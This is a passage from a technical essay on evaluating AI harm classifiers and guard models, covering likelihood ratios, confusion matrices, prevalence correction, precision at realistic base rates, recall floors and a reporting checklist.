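Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found an F1 of about 0.20 and a recall of about 14% for the harmful advice category over the whole test set. Results were similar for a network with 4 million parameters and for Llama Guard, which has 8 billion. The researchers argue that a failure this uniform points to the category's definition rather than a weak classifier.

Their "harmful advice" category is based on an MLCommons category limited to specialized advice, such as medical, legal or financial guidance, but it also includes other harm delivered as advice. Much of this added material does not sound harmful, so models classify it as safe. In other cases, models classify it under the act being advised. The proposed remedy is to return to the narrower MLCommons definition and classify advice on committing a crime under that crime.

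The uniformity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students all learned from Llama Guard's labels and would be expected to miss the same harms. The failure also has a simpler explanation. The study translated Llama Guard's specialized-advice code into "harmful advice", so the training labels contained almost no examples of the part of that category that da Cruz Filho and colleagues had added. On the 1,176 prompts that follow the MLCommons scheme, Llama Guard's F1 for harmful advice is 0.416, about twice the figure for the full test set.

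This supports the remedy, since the teacher and test set should use the same definition. A student trained on correctly labelled examples of the broader category might do much better, so the result does not show that the category is impossible to learn.

Llama Guard's harmful advice category passes the condition against safe text, with a ratio of at least 2.9, even though its recall is 14%. Because the category passed, the low recall was the only sign of a problem.

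HINTBench has a related problem with definitions. Some steps break several rules at once, and annotators gave each step a single label according to a fixed order of priority, with goal first and state last. The prompts used for the published scores did not include this order, so models may have confused "procedural" with "goal" partly because they didn't know which label took priority. Wang and colleagues have since added the order to the prompt they release, but have not recalculated the scores.

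*SafeAtlas-VL* used the same largely automated pipeline to produce its training and test sets, so a guard trained on this data can score well by learning patterns specific to that pipeline. The advantage seems modest, since the guard classified 76.7% of the items correctly and GPT-5.4 classified 73.3% correctly without the same training. But GPT-5.4 also helped label the images, so it is not an independent check. Human reviewers judged 94.3% of 4,500 sampled items to be correct.

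1,000 of the 3,900 items in that matrix belong to a level called "safe leaning disputed", which the benchmark counts as safe when it tests detection. The guard's ratios therefore reflect how it categorizes both the possible harms in these items and clear harms.

### What each publication lets a reader check

The figures for da Cruz Filho and colleagues in this table are for Llama Guard 3 8B.

| Study | Material | Harm passed as safe | False alarms for each label | Misnaming |
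|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Cruz Filho and colleagues | Prompts | 7 of 7 hold | 7 of 7 hold | 24 of 42 certain to hold from F1 scores |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | Images, requests and replies | No safe row | No safe row | 210 of 210 hold |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent transcripts | Only for all mistakes together | No safe row | 20 of 20 hold for each of two models |
| Kang and colleagues | Requests, statements and conversations | Checkable for each risk | Guards do not name harms | Guards do not name harms |

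No publication in the table makes every condition easy to check, although the authors generally had the data to do so. The *SafeAtlas-VL* benchmark contains 1,100 clearly safe items that could have formed a safe row. Wang and colleagues had 136 safe transcripts and could have counted how often each kind of mistake was reported in them. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues publish a confusion matrix with counts for Llama Guard and the half-billion-parameter student, but it is an image, so readers have to copy the numbers out by hand.

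Kang and colleagues report a false-positive rate for each risk alongside its recall, which revealed that one guard model was performing at chance. Its F1 scores alone had made it look better than a model eight times its size.

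## What should a pipeline require beyond beating chance?

The guards in the published studies, including some that caught fewer than 2% of the violations they were given, passed most of the conditions that a reader can check. An engineer could fairly object that beating chance is too low a standard for safety work, since a smoke alarm could meet it by going off only slightly more often in burning houses than in others.

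The objection is right that a pass tells us little, but a failure is much more informative because it means some label is evidence for the wrong category. The test therefore works best as a screen. It needs only a confusion matrix, and a clear failure shows which label and which pair of categories need work.

Whether a given failure matters depends on how the operator uses the labels. Some uses also have requirements that a classifier may not meet even if it beats chance on every category.

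### Filters, queues and reports

A filter that blocks everything with a harm label needs only the conditions in the "safe" column, so the invented classifier's two misnaming failures don't affect what it blocks. How useful a filter is also depends on the language model behind it, because blocking a prompt that the model would have refused anyway doesn't prevent a harmful answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that without the guard, Jev, the language model answered 67.1% of the harmful prompts from one benchmark and 89.0% from another. It also warns that the threshold with the best F1 on prompts may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of refusing harmless requests.

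Routing depends on distinguishing one harm from another. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a pipeline that sends conversations about planned violence against others to a small review team, which can refer imminent threats to the police. At the time, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. If a classifier labels self-harm as a threat to others, it sends a person in crisis to a review that can end in a police referral, and only the reviewer can correct the mistake. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals.

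Reports by category also depend on naming the right category, and false alarms distort them. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked a classifier that sorts AI security incidents into categories and found precision ranging from 93% in one category to 13% in another. A chart of its raw counts would compare a category whose incidents nearly all belong there with one whose incidents mostly don't.

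### Estimating how common each harm is

An operator can correct raw label counts if the classifier's error rates are known. With two categories, the correction is

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings, uses this formula to correct its automated judge's verdicts. The formula divides by Youden's J, which is zero when the judge is at chance, so the correction is then undefined.

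With more categories, each label has an equation that gives its prediction rate in terms of the prevalences and the normalized confusion matrix. The operator measures the prediction rates on traffic and the matrix on a test set, then solves for the prevalences. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows that this works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier, provided that its confusion matrix is invertible and the content of each category has not changed. The invented classifier labels 3.01% of outputs "harassment" and 1.53% "threats", and solving its equations gives the true prevalences of 1.5% and 0.5%. The equations can correct for its harm labels pointing to the wrong harms because the errors are consistent.

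A classifier that passes may not qualify. Foulle's twelve-item example passes with two identical rows. Suppose that harms A and B have identical rows, each giving label j at the rate r(j). The equation for label j becomes

share labelled j = (prevalence of safe) × p(safe,j) + (prevalence of A + prevalence of B) × r(j)

Each label's share of the traffic depends on the prevalences of A and B only through their sum. Traffic with 3% A and 1% B therefore produces the same label shares as traffic with 1% A and 3% B, and collecting more traffic cannot distinguish the two cases.

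Requiring every likelihood ratio to be above 1 rules out identical rows and, with three categories, also guarantees that the matrix is invertible. If it were not invertible, the mix of categories could change without changing the share of items given any label. But whenever the mix changes, at least one category's prevalence must move in a direction that neither of the others does, for example rising while neither of the others rises. Items in that category get its label at a higher rate than items in the other categories do, so the share of items with that label would rise too.

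With four categories, two prevalences can rise while two fall, and the guarantee disappears. Lipton and colleagues describe invertibility as typical when each label goes most often to its own category, but this invented matrix is an exception:

| True category | Labelled first | Labelled second | Labelled third | Labelled fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
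| Third | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Every likelihood ratio is at least 1.6, but two very different mixes of items can still produce the same labels. If half the items belong to the first category and half to the second, each label goes to 25% of them. The same happens if half belong to the third and half to the fourth. If the second mix replaced the first, an operator would see no change in how often each label appears. The classifier's scores might still separate the two mixes, and Lipton and colleagues suggest using scores when the matrix is not invertible.

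A matrix that is almost non-invertible also causes trouble. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the square of the matrix's smallest singular value, which reaches zero when the matrix stops being invertible. Small errors in the matrix can also have large effects when harm is rare. If an evaluator measures the invented classifier's rate of "threats" labels on safe text as 1.1% instead of the true 1.0%, solving the equations gives 1.1% threats and 0.8% harassment instead of 0.5% and 1.5%. Reducing the standard error of that rate to 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 safe outputs.

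### From likelihood ratios to precision

A reviewer wants to know how many of the flagged items are really harmful. Lovell, McCarron and colleagues (2021), in *Taking the Confusion Out of Multinomial Confusion Matrices and Imbalanced Classes*, recommend the odds form of Bayes' rule, which separates the classifier's contribution from that of the traffic:

odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

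They illustrate it with a cancer test that detects 79.2% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy people. If 1% of the people tested have cancer, a person who tests positive has about a 7.7% chance of having it. In an informal sample of doctors, about 95 out of 100 estimated that chance at around 75%.

The same calculation applies to Llama Guard 3 8B. In da Cruz Filho and colleagues' test, it flagged harmful prompts at 15.2 times the rate of harmless ones (the likelihood ratio). If 1% of real prompts are harmful, a flag raises the odds that a prompt is harmful from 1 to 99 to 15.2 to 99. Precision is then 15.2 / (15.2 + 99), or 13%, compared with 99.3% on the mostly harmful test set. The true figure could be higher, because many of the harmless test prompts were chosen to look harmful.

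The rule can also be used to find the ratio needed for a target share of correct flags. For half of all flags to be correct, the ratio has to equal the odds against harm, which are 99 when 1% of prompts are harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which would require a ratio of about 2,000. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall.

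With several categories, a category's false positives can come from any of the others, and they add up. The invented classifier gives the label "threats" to 9.8 safe outputs and 4.5 harassing ones for every real threat it labels correctly, so its precision for threats is 1 / (1 + 9.8 + 4.5), or 6.5%.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) checked the conversion on real data. A detector averaged 95.5% precision on two pools in which most or all items were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% of items were positive, its precision was 18.3%. Bayes' rule, applied to the detector's error rates, had predicted 17.7%.

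The conversion is only as accurate as the false-alarm rate used in it, and that rate depends on the kind of safe text. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), when 2% of cases were attacks, one detector's precision was 11.7% if the safe cases were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all chosen to be difficult. A pipeline can account for this by splitting safe text into an ordinary row and a difficult row, each with its own likelihood ratio and share of traffic.

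### Raising the bar with a margin

Foulle's margin δ makes the test stricter by requiring every likelihood ratio to be at least 1 + δ. With eight categories and δ = 1, balanced accuracy must be at least 2/9, or about 0.22, compared with 0.125 for chance.

The formula behind this minimum, (1 + δ) / (m + δ), takes two steps to prove. Let S be the sum of the recalls. Apart from its diagonal entry, row i adds up to 1 − p(i,i), and the recall of each other category is at least 1 + δ times the entry in row i for that label. Therefore

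S ≥ p(i,i) + (1 + δ)(1 − p(i,i)) = 1 + δ − δ × p(i,i)

Summing over all m rows gives mS ≥ m(1 + δ) − δS, so S/m ≥ (1 + δ) / (m + δ). A classifier can reach this minimum exactly. With eight categories and δ = 1, it would label each category correctly 2/9 of the time and assign each of the seven wrong labels 1/9 of the time.

The guarantee concerns the average, so it allows one category to do very badly. Suppose a classifier has one safe category and seven harm categories, with a recall of 97% on safe text and 90% on six of the harms. It labels only 0.2% of the seventh harm's items correctly, and gives that label to at most 0.1% of the items in any other category. Of the seventh harm's items, 45% are labelled "safe" and pass the filter, 40% are labelled as one other harm, and nearly all the rest are labelled as another. As long as the remaining errors are spread out, every ratio is still at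 least 2 and balanced accuracy is 0.80.

A large enough margin guarantees some recall in every category. If every ratio is at least R, no wrong label can go to more than 1/R of a category's items, so with m categories recall is at least 1 − (m − 1)/R. With eight categories, this minimum is above zero only when R exceeds 7, and it reaches 50% when R is 14. An operator who wants a minimum recall should require it directly.

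### Recall floors, costs and cheap baselines

A recall floor sets the lowest acceptable recall for each category, such as 80% for threats. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) studies how to train a classifier under such floors while minimizing a weighted sum of its error rates. If every category's floor is above 50%, a single-label classifier that meets them all also passes the likelihood-ratio test. Low floors don't guarantee this, since the invented classifier meets a floor of 20% and still fails.

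Some recall floors can't all be met at once. If a single-label classifier can't tell two harms apart at all, its recalls on them add up to at most 100%, so it can't reach 60% on both. Tian and Feng's methods are designed to detect when a set of floors is infeasible, and under their assumptions the probability of detecting this approaches 100% as the training data grow.

One extreme requirement is that the classifier miss nothing. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a guard threshold set at the lowest score of any known harmful item, alongside one that maximizes Youden's J. The first threshold catches every known example, but a single atypical example with a very low score can lower it enough to cause many false alarms. It also doesn't guarantee perfect recall on new text. With 100 known examples, the classifier could still miss about 3% of similar harm.

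Another way to set the bar is to weight mistakes by how bad they are. If a mistake on category k has weight c(k), the rule with the lowest expected weighted error chooses the category for which c(k) times its probability is highest. Tian and Feng show that, under suitable conditions, a recall floor is equivalent to extra weight on its category, so the two methods can lead to the same classifier. Weights are harder to state than recall floors, but they make trade-offs visible. At 1% prevalence, Llama Guard flags about 6.5 harmless prompts for every harmful one, so blocking a flagged prompt is worthwhile if letting a harmful one through is at least 6.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that, in fraud detection, more false alarms may be justified when an alarm triggers a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks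 a routine call.

The rule needs the category probabilities, which depend on the mix of traffic, so an operator who uses costs has to reset the thresholds when the mix changes. Likelihood-ratio conditions and recall floors stay the same.

A simple baseline is a more practical standard than chance because an operator could deploy it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues included a keyword-based model, a regression on the frequencies of words and short strings of characters, and said that a neural model that can't beat it does not justify its added complexity. On the main test of 1,176 prompts, the keyword-based model had a macro-F1 of 0.529, while the best neural student scored 0.503. But the keyword-based model also flagged 25.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.8% for that student.

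The main test contains only harmful prompts, so false alarms on harmless ones don't affect its scores. The two models' margins of error also overlap. Three neural students beat the keyword model on the adversarial test, but the two smallest networks scored below it on both tests. The only advantage of those two networks was a slightly lower false-alarm rate, about 20%.

A baseline can also outperform neural detectors. In the comparison in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, only a word-frequency model kept precision above 50% when 2% of cases were attacks.

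### Choosing between classifiers that pass

An evaluator cannot always rank passing classifiers by their likelihood ratios, because there may be no classifier with the higher ratio in every comparison. Foulle shows that there is none even between two thresholds of the same two-category classifier, if its ROC curve is convex in the usual way. Flagging less text makes a flag stronger evidence of harm but makes the label "safe" weaker evidence of safety.

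Three classifiers in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' study show the same conflict. The last two columns apply their error rates to 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful:

| Classifier | Ratio of a flag | Ratio of "safe" | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-billion-parameter student | 18.5 | 3.3 | 29.2 | 380 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15.2 | 3.6 | 26.4 | 479 |
| DistilBERT student | 7.5 | 3.9 | 22.9 | 1,023 |

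The classifiers rank in opposite orders on the two ratios. Llama Guard misses 2.8 fewer harmful prompts than the half-billion-parameter student but raises 99 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm. DistilBERT is the best of the three if a miss is more than about 156 times as bad. Sampling error makes the cutoff of 35 especially uncertain, but any ranking of these three requires a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

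Occasionally the choice needs no such judgment. OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that the number of flagged images fell by 48% in partners' early trials, although the classifier found just as many abusive images. Precision roughly doubled with no loss of recall, which is an improvement however false positives are weighed against missed images.

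For other uses, the tie-breaker should match the task. Reviewers with limited time need precision at the expected prevalence, while an operator who counts harms should compare classifiers by the errors in their corrected prevalences. Foulle suggests using kappa or the Matthews coefficient for an overall ranking, but only among classifiers that pass.

### A reporting checklist

A developer who publishes a harm classifier could cover most of these needs by reporting:

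- the confusion matrix in counts, with a row for safe text, and how the items were chosen and labelled
- the thresholds, and the data used to set them
- which likelihood-ratio conditions hold, fail or remain undecided, and any labels the classifier never uses
- recall for each category, separately for catching the harm and for naming it, with confidence intervals
- false-alarm rates on ordinary safe text and on difficult safe text
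- precision for each label across a stated range of plausible prevalences
- the results of a cheap baseline on the same items
- for estimates of how common each harm is, the corrected figures and their margins of error
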